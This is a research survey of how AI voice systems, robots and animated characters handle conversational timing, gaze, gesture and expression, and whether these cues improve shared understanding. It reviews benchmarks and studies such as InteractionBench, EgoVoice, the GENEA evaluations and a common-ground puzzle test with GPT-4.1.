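Thinking Machines Lab also tested whether models could speak at the right time without a new request. TimeSpeak tests whether they speak at set times, and CueSpeak whether they respond to a cue in the conversation. Three other tests require the model to react to changes in a video. In one of them, RepCount-A, the model counts repetitions in clips of people exercising. The lab reported that no existing model could meaningfully do any of these tasks, and that its rivals either stayed silent or answered wrongly. A system that starts to speak only after a user's turn would probably fail these tests even if its model could recognise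 the exercises.

All these results come from the lab itself. *Inkling* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab's July announcement of a different model, still described the interaction system as a preview. The system does not seem to have been released more widely by early December.

### One pause, several systems

In September and October 2026, Bastani and Modarressi tested voice systems on real conversations. They selected 427 pauses at which the listener had let the speaker go on and 482 turn ends at which the listener had replied. The main run used 300 of each, chosen at random. Each system received the earlier conversation, then the speaker's turn live, and the researchers compared its response with what the listener had done.

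The table shows what happened at the pauses, where the person always let the speaker continue. The last three systems are hosted, meaning they run on their providers' servers.

| System | Stayed silent | Spoke during the pause | Spoke after the speaker resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 22% | 34% | 38% |
| Moshi | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT Realtime (default endpointer) | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0% | 18% | 82% |
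| Grok Voice | 0% | 7% | 86% |

Grok interrupted the fewest pauses, but this may not be a sign of patience, since the median pause lasted only 0.97 seconds and a system that is slow to reply would also stay silent for that long. The timeline shows one such pause, as when Tom might say "So I loosen the clamp, and then..." before he continues with "...pull the cable through?" The times for the hosted systems are medians over all their replies, while those for PersonaPlex and Moshi cover only the cases in which they spoke during a pause.

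| Time since Tom stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.22 s | PersonaPlex's first words |
| 0.37 s | Moshi's first words |
| 0.50 s | GPT Realtime's endpointer treats the turn as finished |
| 0.97 s | Tom goes on: "...pull the cable through?" |
| about 1.1 s | GPT Realtime's first words |
| 2.7 s | Gemini's first words |
| 3.9 s | Grok's first words |

The hosted systems all treated the pause as the end of Tom's turn, but replied too late to interrupt it. If Tom had paused for two seconds, GPT Realtime would have spoken during the pause. In the study, its version with a faster endpointer spoke during 5% of pauses shorter than 0.8 seconds and 69% of those longer than 2.5 seconds. Latency is enough to explain this pattern, without the system judging whether the speaker had finished. A company that makes its assistant faster could therefore find that it interrupts more.

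Making the endpointer wait for 500 milliseconds of silence instead of 300 reduced the share of pauses that GPT Realtime interrupted from 26% to 17%. The researchers also tried the most patient setting of OpenAI's "semantic" turn detection, which is meant to judge whether the user has finished. With this setting, tested on 173 of the pauses, GPT Realtime interrupted only 6% but stayed silent at only 5%. Its first words usually came about six seconds after the speaker had resumed. Some of these late replies may have been reasonable responses to the silence that the test fed each system at the end.

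PersonaPlex and Moshi stayed silent more often because nothing forces them to respond, so their silence doesn't prove that they judged the pauses well. Moshi also said nothing at 19% of the turn ends, where the person had replied, so some of its silence was probably indiscriminate. PersonaPlex did better on this measure, failing to speak at only about 3% of turn ends. But both models had trouble stopping. About nine in ten of their replies were still going when the researchers cut them off after 30 seconds, though a fault in the test setup makes that figure uncertain. Among the hosted systems, Grok's replies lasted 1.4 times as long as the person's, while the other systems' replies lasted more than three times as long.

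The study puts the machines at a disadvantage in some ways. It treats what one person did as the right answer, although another listener might reasonably have spoken. Human annotators checked 20 of the pauses and heard a backchannel in seven, so the person had not always been completely silent. The researchers also chose especially lively conversations, and the version of GPT Realtime they used dates from August 2025.

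### GPT-Live

OpenAI has since moved to its own full-duplex design. GPT-Live, which became the voice of ChatGPT on 8 July 2026, takes in sound continuously and can decide many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause or interrupt. Like Thinking Machines' system, it passes harder questions to another model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and can keep talking while it waits. GPT-Live launched without support for video or screen sharing, so it could hear Tom hesitate but could not see his hand.

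A model that speaks continuously needs to be monitored while it speaks. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safety software that examines the conversation as it unfolds and can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken warning or end the call.

In OpenAI's tests, people strongly preferred GPT-Live to the company's older voice mode after conversations of five to ten minutes. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), published when the company offered the model to other developers in September, reported that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. Speak, a language-learning company, found that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. Learners often stop to search for a word, so a model that interrupts less suits them well, though the figure comes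 from a customer's early tests on OpenAI's own page.

Timing scores call for caution because they can depend on transmission delay. In *InteractionBench*, GPT-Live passed 86% of the timing tests when the researchers timed its speech as it reached their computer, but 56% when they subtracted the transmission delay of about 1.5 seconds. They could make this correction only for GPT-Live, because no other system they tested has a server that reports its own clock.

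The slower connection may have scored higher because of how one of the tests works. The user pauses for exactly 1.5 seconds in mid-sentence, and the system fails if it starts to speak during that pause. A delay of 1.5 seconds would push a premature reply past the end of the pause, where it could count as a pass. As with Grok, a slow system can appear to be waiting for the user to finish. The lower score probably better reflects the model's judgement, and the higher one what a user on that connection would have heard.

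The chained system in the same benchmark had the second-lowest timing score but the highest score on spoken tasks, at 38 out of 50. A high score on one therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on the other, and a buyer who needs both has to test both. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, a later version of the benchmark used by OpenAI and Thinking Machines, tests timing and task performance together. It uses recorded requests with hesitations and self-corrections, and checks whether the system then uses the right software tools. A system that acts too soon on "book it for Tuesday, no, Wednesday" may book the wrong day as well as seeming rude.

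### Speaking up without being asked

So far, the user has always started the exchange. A good partner also speaks up unasked, as Maria did when Tom reached for the small wrench. Under the 1974 rules, listeners may choose themselves as the next speaker, and they sometimes interrupt to correct a mistake or warn of danger.

Peng and colleagues tested whether full-duplex models can tell when to speak and when to stay silent. They wrote 40 short monologues on everyday topics and recorded them with synthetic voices. Each monologue had ten versions that differed only in one passage, where the speaker might ask the model a question, state something false, describe a dangerous action they were about to take, or say something neutral. They shortened all the pauses to 0.12 seconds or less, so that silence would not prompt the models to speak, and added one version with a 1.5-second silence. They then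 counted how often a model started to speak within four seconds.

| What the speaker did | PersonaPlex spoke | Moshi spoke |
|---|---|---|
| Said something neutral | 10% | 7% |
| Asked the model a question | 34% | 15% |
| Stated something false | 7% | 8% |
| Described an imminent danger | 16% | 10% |
| Fell silent for 1.5 seconds | 83% | 12% |

Questions and silence clearly affected PersonaPlex, dangers had only a small effect, and false statements had none. The models might have been holding back out of something like politeness, so in another version the speaker began by asking them to interrupt if anything was wrong or unsafe, but this made almost no difference. That result fits Instruct-FD, a benchmark in which voice systems often failed to follow instructions about when to take a turn.

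Peng and colleagues then gave the models ten seconds of silence after the key passage. PersonaPlex nearly always spoke, but only 15% of its replies questioned the false statement and 7% warned of the danger. Moshi's figures were 14% and 4%. Many of the other replies continued the topic, sometimes agreeing with the false claim. Waiting for a turn was therefore not the main obstacle. The results don't show whether the models failed to notice the problem or noticed it but didn't mention it. Both models are small, and the study did not test GPT-Live or Thinking Machines' model, which might do better.

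*InteractionBench* includes a similar test, in which the system should correct a grammar mistake while the user is still talking. No system passed, but most people would probably fail too, because the correction had to start between 0.05 and 0.3 seconds after the wrong word and a listener can't easily predict a mistake.

### Help during silent work

People repairing a bicycle or assembling a lamp may say nothing for minutes, so an endpointer has nothing to detect. *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026) measured how much this matters using HoloAssist, a collection of videos in which a person wearing a camera does a task while a human instructor gives spoken advice. Kim removed the instructor's voice, played 170 sessions to several AI systems, and compared the times they spoke with the times the instructor had spoken. Each system also received the name of the task and a list of its steps.

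The instructors spoke about 12 times in an average session of four and a half minutes. Gemini Live (a 2.5 Flash version) spoke 0.25 times per session, GPT-Realtime-2 0.79 times and the older GPT-Realtime 0.94 times. These systems mostly wait for the user to say something, and the users were largely silent. The result reflects the systems' design and doesn't show whether their models understood the videos.

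MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model that chooses once a second between listening and speaking, spoke 4.85 times per session, but only 30% of its remarks were advice. Many others, such as "The person is unscrewing the leg", described the scene without helping the user.

Kim trained this model in two stages. It first learned when instructors spoke and what they said, using about 1,250 other sessions. It then generated ten responses for each of many one-minute stretches of video, and learned to prefer those whose timing was closest to the instructor's. Kim counted a remark as well timed if it began between 2.5 seconds before and 1.5 seconds after the instructor's. On this measure, the model's F1 score rose from 0.11 before training to 0.27 after the first stage and 0.32 after the second. The hosted systems scored 0.03 or less. When people compared short clips, they preferred the fully trained model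 45% of the time and the original 33% of the time.

Speech also takes time, so advice can start at the right moment and still end too late. On average, the instructors finished an instruction 1.7 seconds before the user began the action, and the trained models came close to this. The models still finished too late in about a quarter of the well-timed cases. A chained system, built from a text model and a speech synthesiser, finished too late in 62%, even though Kim assumed that its components caused no delay. This was partly because it spoke less often but for longer. An assistant that says "The larger one" is more likely to be useful than one that first explains what the wrench is for.

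The best-timed model still missed about seven in ten of the moments when the instructor spoke. Some of those misses may not matter, since two instructors would not choose exactly the same moments. Training covered only the kinds of task in HoloAssist, mostly assembling and operating things, so the model might do worse with cooking or outdoor work. Because the videos were recorded in advance, the people in them could not react to the model's advice. In live use, a well-timed "not that one" would change what Tom does next, and the assistant would have to base its next remark on what he did.

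## Can machines produce gaze, gesture and expression that people read correctly?

When Maria says "this one", she points so that Tom knows which wrench she means. A machine in her place would need something to point or look with, such as a robot's arm and head or an on-screen character's body. Engineers can make all of these move, but a movement helps Tom only if he reads it as the designers intended. Researchers have to check this by asking people what they saw or watching what they do next.

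### Robot movements that reveal their goal

When a robot reaches straight for one of two cups that stand close together, the motion is efficient, but for much of the way an observer can't tell which cup it is heading for. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion, which an observer who already knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. The difference is like that between the usual scrawl people use in a diary and the more careful handwriting they use when someone else has to read it.

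To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of its observer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, start from the idea that people expect others to reach their goals efficiently. Every path has a cost, such as its length. For each possible goal, the model calculates how much the path seen so far has added to the cost of getting there:

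extra cost = cost so far + lowest cost from here to the goal − lowest cost from the start to the goal

The probability of a goal is proportional to its weight, which is how likely the goal seemed beforehand multiplied by exp(−extra cost). Each additional unit of extra cost divides that weight by about 2.7.

For example, suppose the cost function is path length and two cups are each 10 units from the robot's hand, 27 degrees apart. The observer initially thinks each cup is equally likely to be the target. The table compares a straight reach at its halfway point with one that has swung 1.5 units away from the wrong cup by then.

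| | Straight reach | Reach with a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Distance so far | 5.00 | 5.22 |
| Distance left to the true cup | 5.00 | 5.22 |
| Distance left to the other cup | 5.99 | 7.20 |
| Extra cost if the true cup is the goal | 0 | 0.44 |
| Extra cost if the other cup is the goal | 0.99 | 2.42 |
| Probability of the true cup | 73% | 88% |

For the straight reach, the weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−0.99) = 0.37, so the correct goal gets a probability of 1 / 1.37, or 73%. The bend lengthens the whole path by only about 4%. It makes both goals look less efficient, but it counts much more heavily against the wrong one. The exact percentages depend on the unit of length, which sets how much a detour matters to this imaginary observer.

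The robot scores a complete movement by averaging the true goal's probability along the path, with more weight on the early part. It then adjusts the path in small steps to raise the score. Any exaggerated bend results from this calculation and isn't explicitly programmed. With three cups in a row, the most legible reach for the middle one is straight, since a bend to either side would suggest one of the others.

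The model compares only the goals on its list, so swinging the hand farther and farther out would push the probability in the cup example towards 99%, even though a person watching would probably think the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path may become.

The study recruited 432 American participants online and divided them between two tasks. They watched videos of a moving dot, a robot called HERB or a human actor reaching for one of two objects. In one task, they stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Legible movements averaged 6.75 on a score that rewarded early correct answers, and predictable ones averaged 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The difference between legible and predictable movements was statistically significant but small, explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

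In the other task, people judged whether the movement was what they had expected. The straight reach matched expectations better for the dot and the human actor, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would move and got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. A robot that plans around people's expectations can easily get those expectations wrong, which may be why the effects were small.

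In a further experiment with 297 people, the dot's goal became clearer as its path became more exaggerated, but only up to a point. Another 90 people saw just the first half of a path and guessed the goal. Their combined confidence and accuracy was highest when the path had a moderate bend. When the bend was very large, they were more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

Later comparisons have found that straight movements can be as clear as curved ones, depending on how humanlike the robot is. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the general approach from reaching to gestures and to deception, which is possible because the calculation used to find the most revealing movement can also be used to find the most misleading one.

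### Where a robot looks when it hands something over

A robot's head can show where its hand is going before the hand arrives. Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014), in *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, first studied where people look when they hand something over. They filmed 120 handovers of water bottles among 12 volunteers. In 68% of them, the giver looked at the place where the bottle would change hands. In another 13%, the giver looked there first, then up at the receiver's face near the end.

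The researchers programmed both patterns into a PR2, a two-armed robot that showed its gaze by turning its head. The robot handed bottles to 102 volunteers at a university event, and the analysis included 96 of them. Each person experienced two of three gaze conditions. People reached sooner the second time, so the researchers compared timing using only each person's first handover. The robot's arm stopped about 2.02 seconds after it picked up the bottle.

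| Where the robot's head turned as its arm extended | Average time at which people reached |
|---|---|
| Towards the ground | 2.54 s |
| To the handover place | 1.91 s |
| To the handover place, then up to the person's face | 2.26 s |

People who saw the robot look at the handover place reached 0.63 seconds earlier than those who saw it look down, and on average they reached before its arm had stopped. No other difference among the three times was statistically significant. The comparison may slightly overstate the gaze cue's effect, because a robot that looks at the ground while offering a bottle may put people off. A comparison with a headless robot would have been useful.

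The participants' preferences were less clear. Of the 32 who compared the two gaze patterns, 21 preferred the one in which the robot looked at their face, but none of the differences in preference was statistically significant. Twelve people praised the robot's eye contact or head movement, and twelve others wrote that they noticed no difference between their two handovers.

Moon and colleagues suggest that looking at the handover place helps people because it tells them where the bottle will be. A follow-up, *Impacts of robot head gaze on robot-to-human handovers* (2015), complicates this explanation. People reached even earlier, and found the robot more likeable, when it looked steadily at their face, which gives no information about the place. Perhaps a look at the face signals that the robot is ready. When the robot's gaze moved between the face and the handover place, people did not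 reach any sooner but thought it communicated the timing better, so a gaze that people find clearer does not always make them act faster.

Reaching early isn't always good, because a person who pulls on the object before the gripper is ready to let go may damage or drop it.

People can also miss a robot's gaze. *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers* explains that a handover draws attention to the robot's hand and away from its eyes. In the experiment, Admoni, Dragan and colleagues (2014) had the robot hold on to the object until it had finished looking towards something else. The delay made people look back at the robot's head. They became more aware of its gaze and more likely to follow it, even when the gaze suggested something counterintuitive.

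These studies are more than a decade old, and the participants in the bottle experiment had no experience with the robot. Moon and colleagues warn that people who are used to a robot might stop watching its head, as people often do with each other in routine handovers. Some newer research concerns the object instead of the robot's gaze. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026), a legged robot with an arm handed 12 people a mug, a ladle, a screwdriver, a hammer and a paintbrush, each of which they used straight away. The researchers compared two ways of choosing how to turn the object. A screwdriver offered handle first shows Tom where to take hold of it, and he is unlikely to miss the signal because he is already looking at the robot's hand.

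### How software generates gestures for speech

A robot reaching for a cup has one clear goal, but a character that talks for a minute needs many gestures with different functions. Researchers usually sort these gestures into four kinds. Beat gestures follow the rhythm of speech and carry little meaning. Iconic gestures depict something, as when a speaker draws a circle in the air for a wheel. Metaphoric gestures treat an idea as a physical thing. Deictic gestures point to something.

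Milkin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*, compared four current systems that generate movement for the whole body. All four learned from BEAT2, a collection of about 60 hours of speech from 25 people with matching recordings of their movements. The systems differ in detail, but broadly they work like this:

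1. One network learns to compress recorded movement into short numerical codes, with separate codes for the face, hands, upper body and lower body.
2. Given a new sentence, the system extracts the rhythm and other sound features from the audio, and the meaning of the words from a transcript.
3. Another network uses both to generate a sequence of movement codes. In two of the systems, it starts from random noise and turns this step by step into a plausible movement, a method called flow matching.
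4. A decoder converts the codes back into movements of the face and joints, which animate the character.

Much recent work tries to make gestures match the meaning of speech as well as its rhythm. SemTalk generates basic rhythmic movement, then blends in more expressive movement where it gives the words a high score for meaning. SemConFlow trains on both matching and mismatched speech to learn which movements do not belong with a sentence. GestureLSM focuses on speed, using fewer steps to turn noise into movement because a character in live conversation must respond quickly.

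Meaningful gestures are hard to learn because they are much rarer than beats, and the same word may go with many different gestures or with none. A system that produces smooth, well-timed beats will therefore resemble its training data most of the time, even if it doesn't use the meaning of the words. The gaze models relied on a similar shortcut, using head direction.

### Natural movement that doesn't fit the words

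Researchers used to check whether gestures suited the speech by showing people a video and asking them, but this is unreliable. In 2020, researchers started the GENEA challenges, in which several teams' systems animate the same character from the same recordings. *A large, crowdsourced evaluation of gesture generation systems on common data* (2021) describes the first challenge, which included real human movement taken from a different stretch of speech to show how much the match between movement and speech affected the ratings.

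Systems with attractive movement received fairly good ratings for how well the movement fitted the speech, even if they did not use the speech. Taras Kucherenko and colleagues later reanalysed the ratings and found a correlation of more than 0.5 between how human-like a clip looked and how well people thought it fitted, although raters had been told to ignore human-likeness when judging fit. In the 2022 challenge, some generated movement looked more human-like than the recorded human movement, but all the generated movement fitted the speech far less well.

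*Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 papers on new systems from leading graphics and computer vision conferences. None had controlled for this effect when testing fit, and only 19 of the 325 possible pairs of systems had been compared directly.

The team then ran its own tests of six systems, with more than 600 raters and 16,000 votes. To test realism, they showed raters two characters without sound and asked which gestured more like a real person. Four of the six systems came close to recorded human movement, and the researchers estimate that people would prefer these systems to the recordings 41% to 46% of the time.

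Raters judged how well movement fitted speech by choosing between two videos with identical movement. One had the original speech and the other had a different passage in the same voice. Because the movement was the same in both, a system gained no advantage from looking natural. Guessing would give 50%, and strong preferences counted double.

| Source of the movement | Preference for the right speech |
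|---|---|
| Recorded people | 74% |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 60% |
| HoloGest | 60% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 57% |
| AMUSE, ConvoFusion, RAG-Gesture | about 50% |

For the last three systems, the movement matched a randomly chosen passage of speech as well as it matched the speech it was generated for. ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture were the two most realistic systems, and DiffuseStyleGesture was the least realistic. The original papers for five of the six systems had reported that their movement fitted speech about as well as human movement did, or better.

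The test measures whether a gesture belongs to one particular sentence, so gestures can score 50% without looking wrong. A system that produced only gentle beats, which can go with almost any sentence, would get that score. Recorded people reached only 74%, because many of their gestures would suit other words too. The match matters at the workbench, where a character that describes how to turn a pedal should not move its hands as if it were describing a chain.

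Milkin and colleagues tested newer systems in October 2026. They chose passages rich in meaningful gestures and showed the clips to 49 people without sound and to 52 others with sound. Recorded human movement had the highest average on all five scales: human-likeness, variety, freedom from animation errors, timing and match with the content. The systems came closest to human movement on variety. SemConFlow scored highest of the four systems on every scale, though four of the study's five authors had developed it.

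The ratings for timing and content were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97 across the generated clips. Systems that do one well may also do the other well, or raters may be unable to judge the two separately. The study did not include clips with mismatched speech, so its content ratings probably also reflect how natural the movement looked.

The same study also measured the loss of meaningful gestures more directly. The researchers took the moments when the real speakers had made a meaningful gesture and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify what each system had produced instead. By Gemini's classification, the systems had replaced between 56% and 74% of these gestures with beats. The true loss could be larger because the measure counts only beats as failures, which means a character that stood still would get a perfect score.

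Other automatic measures matched human ratings less well. One, which gives higher scores to movements that coincide with the rhythm of speech, was negatively correlated with all five human ratings. Another, meant to compare the meaning of the words with the meaning of the movement, had no significant relationship with any of the ratings.

Researchers still often use the older kind of test for new systems. For *GestureFAR* (2026), which generates gestures as the speech arrives, 20 people rated clips for realism, smoothness and match with the speech. For *RoboGesture* (2026), which controls humanoid robots, 100 people chose between movements from different systems for the same audio. These tests can show that people prefer one system's output, but not that its gestures have much to do with the words.

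Pointing should be easier to test, because it has a right answer. *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026) requires systems to decide when and where to point during continuous speech. One system, which retrieves suitable recorded movements, pointed at the targets more accurately than real people did, but raters did not find it more natural. The researchers have yet to test whether viewers can tell what the character is pointing at. Accurate aim may not be enough for that, since people who point and people who watch them tend to use different lines to judge where the gesture is aimed. Viewers might understand a character that aims its arm perfectly more easily than they understand a person, or they might misread it because they are used to human pointing.

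### Faces and voices on a screen

On 9 November 2026, Nuance Labs released Emma, an on-screen character that talks with users face to face. According to *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), the character runs on Nuplex 1.0, a full-duplex model that handles sound and video together. Its face and voice come from an actress who worked with the company to capture how she listens, reacts and speaks.

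The company argues that a voice system should answer when a person would, not simply as fast as possible. Using 1,785 questions from its own recorded conversations, it compared when each system began to reply with when the person in the recording did. Nuplex's timing overlapped with the human timing by 89%, and the next closest system's by 35%.

The measure is sensible, but the gap probably exaggerates Nuplex's advantage. The figures for GPT-Live and Gemini Live include transmission delay, which also distorted GPT-Live's timing scores in *InteractionBench*. Nuance Labs used its own recordings, which may resemble Nuplex's training data. The measure also appears to compare only the overall distribution of reply times, so a system that picked its delays at random from the human distribution would score very well, even if it answered easy questions slowly and hard ones quickly.

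Nuance Labs also lists gaze as one of the turn-taking signals it worked on. Adam Kendon observed in 1967 that people often look away as they begin a long turn and look back at the listener as they finish. A character can likewise look aside during a pause to suggest that it has more to say, or look at the user and stop to offer the turn. An assistant with only a voice has to signal this through words, pitch and silence, and a user may take a pause for thought as an invitation to speak. The reply-timing result doesn't show whether users read Emma's gaze correctly, because it measures only when the system starts to talk. A good test would keep the words and pauses the same, change only the eyes, and see whether people still interrupt.

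A face on a flat screen that looks into the camera seems to look at everyone in the room, which is known as the Mona Lisa effect. This is harmless when one user sits in front of the screen. But an on-screen character can't easily show Tom which wrench on his bench it means by looking down and to the left, whereas a robot can do so, at least roughly, by turning its head.

AI-generated faces tend to show the textbook version of an emotion, whereas professional actors portray the same emotion in many different ways. Nuance Labs cites work by Kramer and colleagues (2026), who found that generated expressions were easier to label and more intense than those in photographs of people posing. The company has a commercial reason to emphasise this, since it presents Emma's smaller, more individual expressions as the remedy. The finding is still plausible, because a generator that learns from pictures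 with labels such as "angry" will tend to produce faces that clearly fit the label.

In another comparison, however, people generally rated generated expressions as less intense than real ones and found them harder to identify. The exception was anger on the faces of Black women, which looked stronger in the generated pictures than in the photographs. A character built with such a tool could repeat a racial stereotype even if its designers didn't intend it. *Emotion Perception in AI-Generated Facial Expressions*, by Ojo and Walther, surveyed more than 200 people and found slight to moderate differences in how they perceived generated and real pictures. The results probably depend a good deal on the generator and what its users ask for.

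A face can look real without showing the right expression. In *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, people could not reliably tell whether the generated faces were real. Viewers' beliefs about a face also affect how they read it. In an experiment reported by Medical Xpress (2023), people saw a smile as less intense if they thought a computer had made it. According to PsyPost, all the faces shown to the 30 participants were real, and only the labels "real" and "fake" differed. A character that openly presents itself as an AI might therefore need a slightly stronger smile to have the same effect, although looking at a labelled still picture is very different from having a conversation.

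Expressions also change how people take the words. Compensis (2026) showed 47 people short videos of generated characters whose faces either suited or clashed with their words, and this affected how plausible people found the statements. It was a pilot study, but it suggests that if an assistant smiles while it warns Tom about the brake cable, he may take the warning less seriously.

A voice has to suit the words in the same way, and it can fail by stressing the wrong word. "Not that one, *this* one" corrects Tom's choice of tool, but stressing "one" instead would make the contrast harder for him to hear.

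### People who read the signals differently

Most of these results come from narrow groups. Dragan and Srinivasa's online participants all lived in the United States, Moon and colleagues' had an average age of 23, and Milkin and colleagues' were all fluent in English. Cues that these participants read correctly may confuse other people. In Bulgaria, a nod can mean "no". Steady eye contact seems attentive in some cultures and rude in others, so the robot that people liked better when it looked at their faces might be less popular elsewhere. The Hadza studies suggest that people from different cultures may also read expressions differently.

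There is little direct evidence on whether adapting to a culture helps. PsyPost reports that people responded slightly more strongly to AI-generated pictures tailored to their own cultural background. But the pictures were not specifically of gaze, gesture or expression, and a stronger emotional response does not show that people read them correctly.

Disability can matter even more than culture. *Evaluating the emotional accuracy of AI-generated facial expressions in neurotypical individuals* (Pagán, Loveland and Acierno, 2025) tested cartoon faces on people without autism or similar conditions, so its results do not show how autistic people would read the same faces. Many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable, and for them a robot that looks up to signal "take it now" could make the handover worse. In sign languages, facial movements are part of the grammar. Raised eyebrows can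 turn a statement into a question in American Sign Language, for example, so the wrong expression on an animated signer may change a sentence's meaning.

If Tom were blind, he would miss the robot's bent reach and its glance at the handover place. If he were deaf, he would see both but miss the stress on "this". A robot that looks at the handover place and also says "here, on your left" would help him in either case, and it would help a sighted, hearing colleague who was watching its hand.

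## Do these signals improve shared understanding and the work itself?

To find out whether a signal improves the work, researchers have to measure how long the work takes, how many mistakes people make and how often partners have to correct each other. Tom might read a robot's glance correctly, and like the robot for it, yet finish the bicycle no sooner. Researchers can also measure shared understanding, because partners who build it up usually settle on short names for things, as the LEGO builders did, and need fewer corrections as they go on.

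### A puzzle shared with GPT-4.1

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts Gergle and colleagues' puzzle for a person and an AI model. A helper sees a pattern of four pieces and tells a worker which of 24 pieces to place, and where. Many of the pieces look alike. The same four pieces return in different arrangements over four puzzles, so the partners can reuse any names they agree on.

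The 40 participants worked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by text chat. Half were helpers, with the model as worker, and the other half had the opposite roles. Within each half, ten people had a shared view, in which the helper received a picture of the board each time the worker sent a message. The other ten had to rely on words.

Pairs with the shared view reproduced the pattern exactly more often (χ² = 11.57, p < 0.001), but pairs did not become more accurate from one puzzle to the next, with or without the view. Pairs also did not use significantly fewer words with the view (p = 0.65), whereas human pairs usually talk more when they lose a shared view, to make up for what they can't see.

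With a shared view, human helpers used fewer words as the puzzles went on, but GPT-4.1's messages did not get significantly shorter. One person wrote "spiral in top left" and then just "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept writing phrases such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" even when it was clear which piece it meant. Without the shared view, the model's messages did get shorter, though the result is borderline, and the researchers think this happened because the model was doing less to check understanding.

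People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. The software that let GPT-4.1 move pieces numbered each piece, and these numbers appeared in the model's messages. Some people then started using them, as in "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers are quick to type, but the person has to remember which number belongs to which piece or ask the model for a list.

Surprisingly, pairs without a shared view asked for clarification and corrected each other less often than pairs with one. In the chat logs, one person working without a shared view asked whether a placement was right. GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next piece. A human helper would probably have asked what was on the board. People may well stop asking after a few replies like GPT-4.1's, which might explain the result.

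The study did not test human pairs, so the contrast with people relies on earlier experiments, many of which used speech instead of typing. Each combination of role and view had only ten participants. Poelitz and colleagues also stress that their results apply to GPT-4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

### Why "understood" may not mean much

When Maria explains something and Tom says "got it", she has some reason to believe him. People sometimes say this without understanding, but Tom will usually remember what he agreed to, and Maria can expect him to act on it later.

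A language model can acknowledge an instruction suitably whether or not it has worked out what the instruction means for the task, because it learned from conversations in which an acknowledgement often follows an instruction. Poelitz and colleagues make a similar point about shared vocabulary. They cite two studies from 2026 in which people and AI models came to use the same words for things, but note that a model might do this just by repeating words already in the conversation.

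One exchange in their experiment shows the difference. A person told GPT-4.1 to place a cream piece with horizontal lines, and then to rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the person asked for the same piece. The model confirmed that it had placed it, but the person had to ask for the same rotation again. The confirmation was accurate, but the model hadn't carried the earlier correction over to the new puzzle. Carrying corrections over in this way is much of what makes common ground useful.

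A better test of understanding is therefore whether the partner later does something that depends on it. If an assistant says it knows which wrench Maria means by "the big one", she learns more by asking for "the big one" ten minutes later, when the tools have moved. This is also why the shared view matters so much in the puzzle, where it lets the helper check the board instead of relying on a "done".

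People may also contribute to the problem. In a 2016 experiment by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, which Poelitz and colleagues cite, people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

### Robots that show what they have noticed

A robot can give evidence of understanding before it acts, by looking at what a person has just pointed to. *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, 2005) tested whether this helps. The robot, Leonardo, had an expressive face and body but did not speak. Each participant taught it the names of three coloured buttons by pointing and talking, then asked it to switch them all on.

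In one version, the robot Leonardo looked at whatever the person pointed to, followed the person with its gaze, and shrugged with a puzzled face when it failed to recognise a sentence. In the other, it looked straight ahead except just before it pressed or pointed to a button, and it nodded or shook its head only to answer a direct question. The robot ran without a hidden operator, so it made real mistakes in recognising speech and gestures.

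The researchers recruited 21 people and analysed videos of 18, nine for each version.

| | With spontaneous cues | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 101 s | 175 s |
| Average number of errors | 3 | 6 |
| Time with no more than one error | 64 s | 82 s |
| Time with two to four errors | 119 s | 184 s |
| Time with more than four errors | 118 s | 401 s |

The gap is widest in the sessions with the most errors, and the videos show how the cues could have produced it. If someone wanted to name the blue button but Leonardo kept looking at the red one, the person noticed at once, pointed to the red button and named that one instead. People often held their finger in place until the robot looked at the right button. Without the cues, people discovered the mistake only when they asked for the blue button and the robot did something else. By then it was hard to tell what had gone wrong.

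The experiment is less conclusive than it looks in the table. Breazeal and colleagues report no significance test for the times or errors, and with nine people in each group, one group may have had more recognition failures by chance. The experiment also tested the cues together, so it doesn't separate the effect of the gaze from that of the shrug. A wrong cue can also do harm. In one session, Leonardo accidentally nodded after a person named a button. The person thought the robot had learned the name and took longer than usual to find out that it hadn't.

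Later trials of robot gaze have produced mixed results. *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot* (2026) describes two trials in which a robot or on-screen character used its gaze to indicate objects. In one, people took longer with the gaze cue, possibly because a robot that looks at people invites them to start a conversation with it. In the other, the robot's head movements reduced errors but did not change how long the task took.

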